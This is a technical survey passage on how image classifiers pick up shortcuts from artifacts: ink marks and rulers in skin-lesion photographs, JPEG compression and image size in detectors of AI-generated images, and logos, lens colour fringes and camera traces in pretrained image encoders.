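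## Ink marks, rulers and coloured patches in skin photographs

A metal token on an X-ray can reveal which hospital took the image. In skin photographs, some artifacts are more closely tied to the diagnosis, because a doctor added them after looking at the lesion.

Dermatologists photograph moles and other lesions through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier held against the skin. Its round lens often leaves the corners of the picture dark. Many images also show a ruler for judging size, or ink that a clinician used to outline an area of interest. Some show a brightly coloured patch on the skin beside the lesion, which researchers also call a bandage or a band-aid.

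Much of the research uses the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which collects images from clinics in several countries. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) searched the 25,331 images in the archive's 2019 edition and found dark corners in 9,187 (36%), rulers in 3,445 (14%) and ink in 621 (2%). They did not break these counts down by diagnosis.

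These artifacts are probably spread unevenly between benign and malignant lesions. Clinicians outline lesions that they want to examine or remove, so ink should be more common around suspicious ones. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* raises this possibility for thick cases of melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer. Rulers are most useful when a lesion's size is a concern, and melanomas tend to be larger than benign moles. Dark corners depend on the instrument, which varies between clinics, and some clinics see far more cancer than others.

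### The same moles with and without ink

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested how ink marks affect the diagnoses of a commercial network approved in Europe as a medical device. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images. The researchers photographed 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas) with and without marks in gentian violet, a purple surgical dye. They also cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink.

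In the results table, sensitivity is the share of melanomas that the network flags, and specificity is the share of benign moles that it does not flag. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Photographs | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Benign moles flagged (of 107) | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 17 | 95.7 | 84.1 | 0.969 |
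| Marked | 23 | 58 | 100 | 45.8 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 100 | 97.2 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the number of false alarms. At least 41 benign moles must have gone from correctly to incorrectly classified. The rise in sensitivity comes from a single melanoma, so it means little.

The AUC fell much less than the specificity, probably because the ink raised the scores of both moles and melanomas and mostly preserved their ranking. The specificity depends on a fixed cut-off, and the ink pushed many moles above it. The AUC for marked photographs was calculated with ink on every lesion. In a clinic where only some lesions are marked, a marked mole could score higher than an unmarked melanoma, which would lower the AUC further. If doctors marked mainly melanomas, the ink would instead make the network look better than it is.

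The cropped photographs produced fewer false alarms than the unmarked ones, so cropping did more than remove the ink. It also cut away surrounding skin and probably made the lesion larger in the network's input. Comparing only marked and cropped photographs would therefore have exaggerated the effect of the ink.

Winkler and colleagues suggest that the network learned the association because marks were more common in the melanoma images it was trained on. This is plausible but unproven. The network might also mistake any dark violet area for pigment, regardless of how the marks were distributed in its training images.

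### Why the paired design is stronger than a heat map

In an archive, marked and unmarked images may differ in more than the mark, as with the tagged horse pictures. The paired design compares each lesion with itself, so its shape and colour stay the same. The angle or lighting may vary slightly between the two photographs, but this is unlikely to produce a net change of 41 moles.

Winkler and colleagues also computed heat maps (gradient-based attribution maps), which linked the blue marks to the false positives. The maps alone could not have shown how many classifications the ink changed.

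Heat maps can also mislead about the direction of an effect. *Patchnet* (2017) applied Grad-CAM, which combines a network's late activations into a coarse map for one category, to images from an ISIC competition. The maps marked bandages beside benign lesions as evidence of cancer, which is surprising because coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions in the larger ISIC collection described below. The network may have learned an odd rule from its 2,000 training images, or the maps may have been wrong. Adding and removing a bandage would have shown which.

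A ruler highlighted in a heatmap is similarly ambiguous. According to *CAMEO* (2026), a refined version of Grad-CAM responds strongly to sharp, high-contrast edges and consistently highlights the ruler in the upper right corner of images from HAM10000, which is part of ISIC 2019. *CAMEO* uses the maps to generate training images, so it sets that corner of the map to zero to keep the ruler out of its masks. This does not show whether the classifier relied on the ruler.

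Physician's Weekly summarises a later study in which Winkler and colleagues superimposed scale bars on dermoscopic images. Sensitivity did not change significantly, but four of the scale bars lowered specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the network flags every benign lesion as a melanoma. Two scale bars also significantly reduced the AUC from 0.953, one to 0.520 (close to guessing) and the other to 0.848. The size of the effect evidently depends on the design of the scale bar, so a network that performs well with one kind of ruler may still fail with another.

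### Patches that occur only beside benign lesions

The imbalance is clearest for coloured patches. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, used 21,654 ISIC images with a definite diagnosis, 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant. Patches appeared in roughly half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. The exact count was 9,209 of 19,370 benign images (48%) in *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), which used almost identical data.

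None of the more than 2,000 malignant images has a patch, which chance cannot explain. The patches probably came from a contributor that photographed only harmless moles, in which case a patch works like a hospital marker. Ranking the images solely by whether they lack a patch would give an AUC of about 0.74. Since 52% of the benign images also lack one, the formula for the hospital rule in the previous section gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1 - 0.52) = 0.74$.

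Rieger and colleagues fine-tuned a VGG16 network on these images. Its AUC was 0.93 on the whole test set and 0.87 on the test images without patches. Another copy, trained without any patch images, scored 0.93 and 0.88. Because the gap was nearly as large in the second copy, most of it cannot come from a rule that the network learned from patches.

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) suggests that benign images with patches may be easier to classify even if the network ignores the patch, because they are consistently at a smaller scale. High accuracy on these images is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on the patch.

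Rieger and colleagues found that including images with coloured patches in a network's training data lowered its AUC on images without patches by only about 0.01. Heat maps indicated that the network did use the patches, and the researchers then penalised this during training. A network can apparently rely on a patch when one is present and still learn a reasonable amount about moles.

Other networks depend on patches more heavily. In *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks*, the uncorrected network wrongly classified half of the benign lesions as malignant when the test data contained no patches. The position of the patch did not seem to matter.

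These tests leave out the most dangerous case, a melanoma with a patch beside it, because the collection contains no such image. A network that classifies any mole with a patch beside it as harmless could miss the cancer without losing accuracy on the test set.

In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders and colleagues simulated this case inside a network. They fine-tuned VGG16 to a test accuracy of 82.15% on ISIC 2019, where they found the patches only in the class "melanocytic nevus", the ordinary mole. They then estimated the artifact direction, along which the network's internal activations differ between images with and without a patch. Adding this direction to the activations of every image is a form of insertion test.

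Adding the direction at the tenth layer raised the average probability of "melanocytic nevus" from 0.51 to 0.94 and lowered that of the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.11. At the fourth layer, the probability of the correct diagnosis fell less, to 0.30. Adding the direction to the raw pixels lowered both probabilities, so it did not represent anything specific to moles there.

The two averages at the tenth layer are inconsistent if both cover all the images equally. The initial 0.51 implies that about half of the images show ordinary moles, for which "melanocytic nevus" is the correct diagnosis. If the network gives that class an average probability of 0.94, the average for the correct diagnosis cannot be below about 0.45. Weighting the nine diagnoses equally would give about 0.11, because the network would be right about only one of them. The low figure is therefore probably an average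 over diagnoses, not over patients.

The result is still strong evidence that the network associates the direction with harmless moles. Relevance maps for a classifier built on the direction highlighted the patches precisely at the tenth layer but only diffusely at the fourth, so at the tenth layer the direction seems to represent the patch and not some other property of the images. However, adding a direction to every image may have a larger effect than a real patch, and the researchers used the network's training images. Photographing melanomas with and without a patch, as Winkler and colleagues did with ink, would be a better test.

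### Classifying lesions that the network cannot see

In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) asked how much a network could learn from the parts of an image outside the lesion. They used 2,594 ISIC images and 872 images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. They progressively hid the lesion in four versions of the images, then trained and tested a network on each version.

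| Version | What remained visible |
|---|---|
| Full image | Everything |
| Lesion blacked out | The outline of the lesion and the surrounding skin |
| Black box over the lesion | The surrounding skin, with the size of the box indicating the size of the lesion |
| Box of at least 250 by 250 pixels in an image of 299 by 299 | Roughly the outer 30% of the image |

The AUC fell at each step, but with the largest box it was still above the 67% that 157 German dermatologists achieved on 100 complete images in another study. As a check, the researchers trained and tested the network on entirely black images, and the AUC was 50%, as expected. For the hardest lesions to diagnose, hiding information made almost no difference, which suggests that the network had not learned useful medical signs for them.

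Bissoto and colleagues saw the same pattern, with lower scores, when they trained on ISIC and tested on the Atlas. The two collections must therefore share some cues outside the lesion. A cue found only in one clinic's images could not explain this result unless that clinic had contributed to both collections.

The comparison with dermatologists is less informative than it seems, because the dermatologists judged different images. The Atlas contains many textbook examples, and a standard seven-point checklist reached an AUC of 91.7% on it when applied to the features its editors had recorded.

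Bissoto and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they argue that the largest box left no medically relevant information. They kept a wider box for any lesion that needed more than 250 pixels, so the largest lesions still stood out, and melanomas tend to be large. Surrounding skin can also contain legitimate clues. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas* lists the lack of visible surrounding skin as a limitation because it makes sun damage hard to judge.

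These experiments also cannot show which artifact is responsible. *CAMEO* cites them as evidence that networks use rulers, ink, hair and frame borders, but Bissoto and colleagues did not test these separately. As with the covered lungs, the experiments do not show what an ordinary network uses when it can see the lesion.

Bissoto and colleagues also gave the network only the clinically important parts of the lesion, using maps of features such as pigment networks and streaks. It did worse than a network that saw only the surrounding skin. Adding the maps to the full image did not help. The researchers take this as a sign that dataset bias inflates their results, but they also note that the ISIC maps are less detailed than the Atlas records, so the network may simply have received poor information.

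*Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset* (2020) extended the work with masks that preserve the lesion's shape. These masks gave no better accuracy than masks that removed all clinically meaningful information. Doctors look for irregular borders, so shape should help, but the software that outlined the lesions failed on a handful of images.

### Current dermatology models

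Newer models are considerably more accurate. HMP Global Learning Network's *Foundation AI Model Surpasses Early-Career Dermatologists but Falls Short of Experts* reports on a comparison of 652 physicians with three AI models on 1,117 cases chosen to represent everyday practice. Expert dermatologists were right in 74.2% of cases, a modern foundation model in 72.2% and a first-generation convolutional network in 56.7%. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* adds that the models were good at spotting malignant lesions but did not do as well at naming the exact disease.

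Shortcuts that fail outside the training collection could explain the older network's low score, but older networks are also weaker in other ways. The foundation model's high score does not rule out shortcuts. If doctors mostly mark lesions that they already suspect, a model that uses ink as a sign of cancer will be right more often on realistic cases. But it will fail on marked moles that turn out to be harmless, which is where a second opinion would be most useful.

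The masks from Wegley and colleagues make removal tests possible on thousands of existing images, but software would have to fill in the skin under the ink or ruler, and such editing can leave a trace. Photographing the same lesion with and without the artifact avoids this problem, but the patient has to be present for both photographs. The masks could also be used to count the artifacts in each diagnosis, at least for images whose diagnosis ISIC has published.

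## JPEG compression in detectors of AI-generated images

Unlike ink marks or rulers, JPEG compression artifacts are usually not visible to a viewer, because they come from the file format in which an image is stored. They matter most for detectors of AI-generated images, which classify images as real or generated. Journalists, content moderators and forensic examiners use these detectors, and *Déjà VAE* (2026) points out that a false accusation can harm a real person.

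### How JPEG works and what trace it leaves

JPEG makes image files smaller by discarding detail that people hardly notice. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, starting at the top left corner. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) then describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from an even tone at the lowest frequency to a fine checkerboard at the highest. JPEG divides the strength of each pattern, its coefficient $F_{uv}$, by a step size $q_{uv}$ and rounds the result to a whole number. To display the picture, software multiplies the whole number by the step size again, which gives

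$$\hat{F}_{uv} = q_{uv}\cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{F_{uv}}{q_{uv}}\right)$$

The file header lists the step sizes in a quantisation table. The steps are generally larger for high frequencies, and they grow as the user lowers the quality setting from its maximum of 100. In the most common tables for brightness, the step for the highest frequency is 8 at quality 96 and 79 at quality 60. A coefficient of 30 at that frequency therefore becomes 32 at quality 96 and 0 at quality 60.

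JPEG compression removes some fine detail, makes coefficients cluster at multiples of the step sizes, and leaves slight jumps between neighbouring blocks, which form an eight-pixel grid. According to *Beyond Spectral Peaks* (2025), this grid can obscure the traces that image generators leave.

PNG compression is lossless, so converting a JPEG to PNG preserves the traces of JPEG compression, even though the new file extension no longer indicates it. *BIAS-ID* (Ricker, Fischer and Quiring, 2026) left one group of generated images out of its tests because the files were PNGs that had previously been JPEGs.

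### Format and size in GenImage

Photographs collected from the web are mostly JPEGs, while researchers usually save generated images as PNGs. A detector trained on a dataset that combines the two can easily learn to classify images with JPEG traces as real.

Differences in JPEG compression between real and fake images were a problem before current image generators existed. Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024), in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, trace the problem back to at least 2013, when researchers noticed that a dataset of doctored and untouched photographs used different JPEG qualities for the two groups. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports an extreme case among 250 real and 250 generated portraits from one collection. All the real portraits had one quantisation table and all the generated ones another, so a program could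 separate them using the file header alone.

Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, studied the effect of JPEG compression in GenImage, a benchmark that combines ImageNet photographs with a similar number of images from eight generators. The photographs are JPEGs, mostly at quality 96, and the generated images are PNGs. Many of the photographs are also around 450 by 450 pixels, while each generator produces squares of one fixed size, from 128 pixels a side for BigGAN to 1,024 for Midjourney.

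Grommelt and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 detector for each generator and then compressed the generated test images. Accuracy fell sharply even at JPEG quality 95. Almost all the images that the detectors still classified as generated were generated, but the detectors missed far more generated images than without compression. A JPEG shortcut would produce this result, but it could also happen if compression had erased traces left by the generator.

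To separate these explanations, the researchers compressed real photographs, which have no such traces to lose. They used portraits from the FFHQ collection, stored as PNGs. The detector trained on Midjourney images classified 80.5% of the PNG portraits correctly. This rose to 94.8% after compression at quality 95, 98.9% at quality 90 and 100% at quality 60. This is an insertion test, and it shows that JPEG traces push a picture towards "real". The detector did not rely on format alone, though, because a pure format detector would have classified all the PNG portraits as generated. (FFHQ's creators took the portraits from Flickr, so some traces of earlier compression may also have survived.)

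Image size was a second shortcut. The detectors shrink every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, which halves the width of a typical photograph but barely changes a 256-pixel image, and the amount of shrinking leaves a trace. Grommelt and colleagues tested this with detectors they had trained on files of matching JPEG quality, because the format cue would otherwise have hidden the effect. The detectors made more mistakes on real photographs that were about the same size as the generated images in their training data. The BigGAN detector, for example, failed mainly on very small photographs. The Stable Diffusion detector showed no clear trend, probably because Stable Diffusion's 512-pixel images are close in size to most photographs.

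### What happens after matching the formats

For the matched training set, Grommelt and colleagues kept only real photographs at JPEG quality 96 and compressed the generated images to the same quality. The table gives accuracy averaged over all combinations of training and test generators, and guessing would give about 50%.

| JPEG quality of test images | Trained on original files (%) | Trained on matched files (%) | Gain (points) |
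|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 53.9 | 67.2 | 13.3 |
| 80 | 50.6 | 59.4 | 8.8 |
| 60 | 50.6 | 55.1 | 4.5 |

Matching helped most where compression was mild. At quality 60, even the matched detectors were barely better than guessing, so they had weaknesses besides the format shortcut.

The researchers then matched size as well, for the three generators whose images are 512 pixels wide. This cut the training data from about 320,000 images to 75,000, but average accuracy across generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet-50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for Swin-T, a vision transformer. These gains of about 11 points don't come from the format alone, because matching only the JPEG quality improved accuracy across generators marginally, and this experiment also changed the sizes, the cropping and the balance of ImageNet classes.

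Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion images became about 7 points less accurate on images from Wukong, another 512-pixel generator. Their earlier accuracy on Wukong images had probably depended partly on the shared size.

Matching compression also matters in tests, even when a detector was not trained on GenImage. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found that heavy compression slightly raised the AUC of one training-free detector, as if compression made generated images easier to recognise. Saving all images at quality 95 halved that increase but barely changed the detector's relative performance across generators. According to *Where Detectors Fail* (2026), compressing GenImage's generated images at quality 96 before testing is now an established protocol.

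Compressing all the images again can create a new shortcut. Many developers compress training images at random qualities, but Grommelt and colleagues note that the photographs then go through JPEG twice and the generated images only once. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which the real images were WebP files, another compressed format, and the generated ones were JPEGs. Converting the generated images to WebP did not remove the grid left by JPEG compression. If the researchers had then saved all the images as JPEGs, the new grid would have lined up with an old one only in the generated images, and a detector could have learned to use that difference.

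### Training on aligned pairs

Real and generated images still differ in content when their files are matched after collection. Since 2024, several groups have instead made each generated image from a real one, so that the two have the same content and size.

The simplest method, from *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (2024), passes a photograph through the autoencoder of a latent diffusion model. The encoder turns the photograph into a compact list of numbers, and the decoder, which the model also uses to generate images, turns those numbers back into pixels. The resulting picture is nearly identical to the photograph but contains the decoder's traces.

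Guillaro and colleagues also ran the diffusion steps in between. They gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 a photograph with an empty mask, which made the model regenerate the picture without changing its content. They also made versions with a replaced object, some with the original background restored. This produced 309,102 generated images from 51,517 photographs. Averaged over ten test sets, balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on real and generated images) rose from 61.9% with pairs that shared only a text description to 80.7% with plain reconstructions and 96.4% with the full method. The text-paired detector had an AUC of 93.5%, so it ranked images well, but many of its scores were on the wrong side of the fixed cut-off. All versions used random JPEG compression during training, so the compression alone could not have produced the gain.

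Aligning generated images with real ones can leave a compression difference even when the two look identical. Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025) found in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* that reconstructions have more high-frequency detail than their originals, probably because JPEG had removed it from the photographs and the decoder put some back. A frequency-based detector identified 93% of the reconstructions, but far fewer after the researchers removed a small share of the highest frequencies.

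Their remedy, dual data alignment (DDA), has three steps. It reconstructs the photograph with the autoencoder, replaces the high-frequency DCT coefficients of the result with those of the original, and blends the two pictures:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = r\,x_{\text{real}} + (1-r)\,x_{\text{syn}}$$

The random number $r$ sets how close the blend is to the photograph. Training on only 11,800 photographs and their counterparts gave a balanced accuracy of 95.5% on GenImage with matched formats, compared with 86.2% for plain reconstructions. On Synthbuster the figures were 94.6% and 85.2%. Synthbuster's real photographs are uncompressed, so a detector cannot score well there by treating JPEG traces as a sign of a real picture.

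A weakness of aligned pairs is that all the generated images share the traces of one process. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) repeated the autoencoder method and found that the detectors worked on generators with the same autoencoder but struggled with others. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, found a similar imbalance in DDA, which averaged 90.0% on diffusion models but 72.5% on generative adversarial networks (GANs). They added pairs made with SRGAN, a GAN that sharpens shrunken photographs. Mixing both kinds of pair in one training set gave a weak compromise, so they trained two networks separately and combined them, which raised the averages to 92.2% and 89.8%.

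### Results on recompressed and resized images

A detector that gets worse after compression does not necessarily use a format shortcut. Ricker and colleagues distinguish a lack of robustness, where compression destroys useful traces and makes the detector less certain, from a bias, where compression shifts every picture towards the same category. Their measure is the score shift. If $C(x)$ is a detector's score for image $x$, from 0 for real to 1 for generated, and $T$ is a change such as JPEG compression, then

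$$\Delta(x) = C(T(x)) - C(x)$$

When compression only destroys evidence, the scores of real pictures rise and those of generated ones fall, and the two average shifts roughly cancel. They don't cancel when the detector has a bias. To check this, Ricker and colleagues trained three detectors on the same 800 photographs and 800 matching generated images, changing only how they compressed the training files. The table shows the shifts averaged over a range of JPEG qualities. Overall sensitivity combines the real and generated shifts and can reach 2.

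| Training files | Shift on real images | Shift on generated images | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both categories at random qualities | +0.08 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| Real at quality 80, generated uncompressed | −0.49 | −0.57 | 1.06 |
| Real uncompressed, generated at quality 80 | +0.62 | +0.25 | 0.88 |

Detectors trained on the same photographs can therefore learn opposite rules, depending on which category was compressed. The last two detectors had very similar accuracy on a standard robustness test, which compresses both categories equally.

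Ricker and colleagues then tested six published detectors and found bias in all of them. The detector by Guillaro and colleagues was stable under mild and moderate JPEG compression on the main test set, but its output changed when images were shrunk. JPEG compression shifted the predictions of two others, AIDE and SPAI, strongly towards "real". On one dataset, AIDE's accuracy improved as compression increased. This can happen when a detector initially misclassifies many real photographs, because a shift towards "real" then corrects more errors than it causes.

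Detectors still fail in other tests. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) applied published detectors, without retraining, to images from 20 subsets of a recent benchmark. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

| Detector | JPEG quality 100 | JPEG quality 70 | JPEG quality 30 | Half size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 74.7 | 73.2 | 64.8 | 71.2 |
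| DRCT | 73.4 | 71.1 | 64.7 | 63.1 |
| DDA | 85.0 | 77.2 | 70.5 | 75.4 |
| GAPL | 91.3 | 85.8 | 74.7 | 92.7 |
| CuRe | 92.8 | 92.7 | 90.4 | 92.2 |

DRCT and DDA both learned from aligned pairs, but alignment did not fully protect DDA from compression. It lost 14.5 points between quality 100 and quality 30. CuRe barely changed, but it is the study's own method, so an independent test would be more convincing. Quality 30 is severe compression, and part of the loss there may occur because it removes the evidence that an image was generated.

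Images that circulate online go through this kind of processing repeatedly. Guillaro and colleagues collected 1,400 copies of real and generated pictures that had gone viral. One day after a picture first appeared, most competing detectors had fallen below 70% balanced accuracy, while their own averaged about 92% even after many days. *Déjà VAE* reports that every method it tested flagged some degraded real photographs as generated, and concludes that a widely used benchmark overstates performance on images in circulation.

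### Evidence or artifact

A detector of generated images cannot ignore low-level traces the way a horse classifier can safely ignore the copyright tag. As Ricker and colleagues point out, generated pictures often look just like photographs, so the faint traces left by the camera or generator are the legitimate signal. Compression and resizing leave similar traces and can alter or erase the useful ones.

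One reasonable way to tell real evidence of generation from a shortcut is by the cause of the trace. The decoder's pattern comes from generating the image, while the JPEG grid normally comes from saving it. Even if most photographs online are JPEGs and most generated images start as PNGs, the format is poor evidence because anyone can change it by saving the file again. A trace that is hard to remove without damaging the picture is more useful.

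The criterion does not settle every case. Grommelt and colleagues note that diffusion models trained on JPEGs can imitate compression artifacts, in which case a JPEG-like pattern is itself a product of generation. They suggest that some detectors may distinguish real compression from imitations of it. (Compression traces also survive in the features of general-purpose networks, which many detectors use.)

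High-frequency detail is the most disputed example. Chen and colleagues treat the surplus of it in reconstructions as a bias. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) treats an upward bend at the high end of the spectrum as useful evidence, and found that the bend was still visible after reconstructions were compressed at quality 60. The two positions are compatible if the total amount of detail depends on how the photographs were stored, while the shape of the bend comes from the decoder. Comparing reconstructions with photographs that have never been compressed would test this. If the bend disappeared, it would be an artifact of pairing reconstructions with JPEGs.

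DDA replaces high frequencies entirely, so it probably discards some genuine evidence as well. Its better scores on Synthbuster suggest the trade-off was worthwhile there, although the blending step also contributed to those scores.

Phone cameras make the distinction between real and AI-generated images less clear. Chen and colleagues noticed that some smartphone photographs contain traces like those in generated images, probably because the phone's software uses AI to enhance them. Such a trace would be genuine evidence of AI processing, but the photograph would still show a real scene.

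## Logos, compression settings and camera models in pretrained image encoders

Compression and camera traces also affect networks unrelated to detecting generated images. When developers reuse a pretrained network with a new classifier on top, they call the pretrained part an encoder. It turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers (384 to 2,048 for the encoders below), and the new classifier receives only that list.

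An artifact that changes the embedding can therefore affect every classifier built on it. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the embedding of picture $x$. The simplest classifier multiplies it by learned weights $w$ and adds a constant:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \Phi(x) + \theta$$

If a logo shifts the embedding by $\delta$, the score of a linear classifier with weights $w$ changes by $w \cdot \delta$. When logos correlate with a category in the developer's training images, training adjusts $w$ to exploit the shift. When those images contain no logos, training does not force $w \cdot \delta$ to be zero, so a logo in a later image can still change the prediction. Only an encoder that discards the logo, so that $\delta$ is close to zero, removes this risk for everyone who uses it.

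### Chromatic aberration in 2015

Encoders are often trained without category labels, but they can still learn shortcuts, as Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) found in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*. They gave a network two patches from one photograph and trained it to predict which of eight positions the second occupied relative to the first. They expected this to require recognising objects and their parts. To prevent easier solutions, they left a gap of about half a patch between the patches and shifted each at random by up to 7 pixels, so that a line or texture running across both would be less helpful.

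The network used a different clue, chromatic aberration, which occurs because lenses focus colours slightly differently. In some cameras, it makes the green part of the image a little smaller than the red and blue parts. The separation between green and magenta shows where a patch lay relative to the lens, and knowing this for both patches is enough to solve the puzzle. The researchers noticed the problem when they searched for similar patches and some of the matches came from the same place in other photographs, regardless of content.

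To confirm that a colour cue reveals a patch's position, the researchers trained a network to predict the patch's coordinates. On the 10% of images where it did best, the average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Selecting the best images overstates the network's accuracy, but removing the colour cue raised the error to 0.321, eliminating more than half of the advantage over guessing the centre.

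*Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (2015) removes the chromatic aberration cue by subtracting from each pixel its component along the green-magenta axis, $a = [-1, 2, -1]$. For example, a pixel with red 100, green 130 and blue 100 becomes an even grey of 110. Discarding two of the three colour channels at random worked about as well. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) instead blurs the colour information and keeps the brightness sharp, which preserves more of the colour pattern.

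### Attributing similarity to pairs of pixels

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for artifacts in encoders that people actually use. Their study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. An encoder has no category score to attribute, so they attributed the similarity between two pictures, measured by the dot product of the embeddings:

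$$y = \Phi(x) \cdot \Phi(x') = \sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x')$$

Their method, BiLRP, applies LRP to each entry $k$ of both embeddings and multiplies the results:

$$R_{ii'} = \sum_k R_i^{(k)}(x)\; R_{i'}^{(k)}(x')$$

Here $R_i^{(k)}(x)$ is the relevance of pixel $i$ to entry $k$. This gives a score for every pair of pixels, one from each picture. The researchers sum these scores over larger patches and draw lines between the patches that contribute most.

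As an invented example, suppose an embedding has two entries, one for lettering and one for truck bodies. The first picture has the values 3 and 1 and the second has 2 and 2, so their similarity is $3 \times 2 + 1 \times 2 = 8$. If LRP traces the lettering entry to a corner logo in both pictures, the logos account for 6 of the 8. The encoder would correctly rate the pictures as similar, but mostly because of the logos.

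This matters for classification because a support vector machine trained on embeddings scores a new picture by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training pictures.

### Which encoders relied on text

Kauffmann and colleagues compared four encoders: CLIP, PubMedCLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. PubMedCLIP is a copy of CLIP fine-tuned on captioned medical images. SimCLR and Barlow Twins were trained without captions to give similar embeddings to two altered versions of the same picture. They also tested an ordinary network trained on ImageNet labels.

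For two pictures of garbage trucks, CLIP's similarity came from a text logo in the bottom left corner of both. Anders and colleagues had found a mark in the same place in this ImageNet class. SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the trucks themselves. (On pictures of fish, all three responded to the people holding the fish, but people are part of the scene and not an artifact.)

The researchers then trained classifiers on the embeddings to distinguish eight kinds of truck, and pasted a similar logo into all 400 test pictures.

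| Encoder | Accuracy on original pictures (%) | Accuracy with logo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 |
| CLIP without five text-sensitive feature maps | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| Trained on ImageNet labels | 83.8 | 83.2 |

CLIP's drop in accuracy with the logo amounts to 18 pictures. On pictures with the logo, 55.1% of its errors were other vehicles labelled as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other encoders. A logo shortcut would produce this pattern. Deleting the five internal feature maps that responded most to text almost eliminated the drop. Deleting twenty lowered accuracy to 81.2% with or without the logo, so those maps also contained useful information. Even with the logo, CLIP was more accurate than SimCLR and level with Barlow Twins, so anyone choosing an encoder by accuracy would have had little reason to avoid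 it.

To test PubMedCLIP, Kauffmann and colleagues combined X-rays from NIH and GitHub-COVID, as DeGrave and colleagues had done. A linear classifier on the embeddings reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. It correctly classified all 45 negative test images from NIH but wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 negative images from GitHub-COVID (40%). Using BiLRP, they found that text annotations accounted for the similarity between pairs of infected patients' X-rays, and they attribute the false positives to this.

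That is plausible, but they did not remove the annotations and repeat the test. The GitHub-COVID negatives may also be harder to classify for medical reasons, for instance if they show other lung diseases. The case for a text shortcut is therefore stronger for the trucks than for the X-rays.

### Resizing noise in an anomaly detector

Kauffmann and colleagues' last example involves factory inspection. Manufacturers have few pictures of faulty products, so they often train a detector on good ones and flag whatever looks different. A simple detector called D2Neighbors scores a picture by its pixel-by-pixel distance from the most similar training pictures. On five kinds of product from MVTec-AD, a benchmark of industrial photographs, it reached an average F1 score of 0.92. (F1 combines the share of faults found with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)

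The researchers extended LRP to divide relevance by frequency as well as by pixel. They inserted a step that converts the image into DCT frequencies and back, which changes neither the image nor the score. Much of the irrelevant evidence was high-frequency detail. Their resizing code had shrunk each image by keeping some pixels and ignoring the ones between, which leaves fine noise.

They then switched to a smoother resizing method, as an engineer might during a software update. D2Neighbors' F1 score fell to 0.80 and its share of missed faults rose from 4% to 26%, even though the pictures were now cleaner. Without the noise, all the products had lower anomaly scores, so fewer faults exceeded the threshold. The F1 score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that compares features from a pretrained network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Blurring every picture before training and testing brought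 D2Neighbors back to 0.93 and PatchCore to 0.96.

The noise is an artifact but not quite a shortcut in the sense used so far, because it occurs in pictures of both good and faulty products. The detector failed because its threshold was only right for pictures with the noise. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported that every anomaly detector it examined at least sometimes gave right answers for the wrong reasons.

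### Recovering the compression setting and the camera

Encoders may also preserve traces that, unlike logos, people cannot see. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 encoders without retraining them: 24 vision-language encoders such as CLIP, 11 trained on ImageNet labels, and 12 self-supervised encoders, which learned from images alone. For each encoder, they trained a linear classifier to recover twelve labels from the embeddings.

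| Label | Set by | Possible values | Accuracy by guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Processing | 6 | 16.7 |
| Sharpening | Processing | 3 | 33.3 |
| Amount of resizing | Processing | 3 | 33.3 |
| Resizing method | Processing | 4 | 25.0 |
| Camera maker | Camera | 9 | 11.1 |
| Camera model | Camera | 88 | 1.1 |
| Smartphone model | Camera | 12 | 8.3 |
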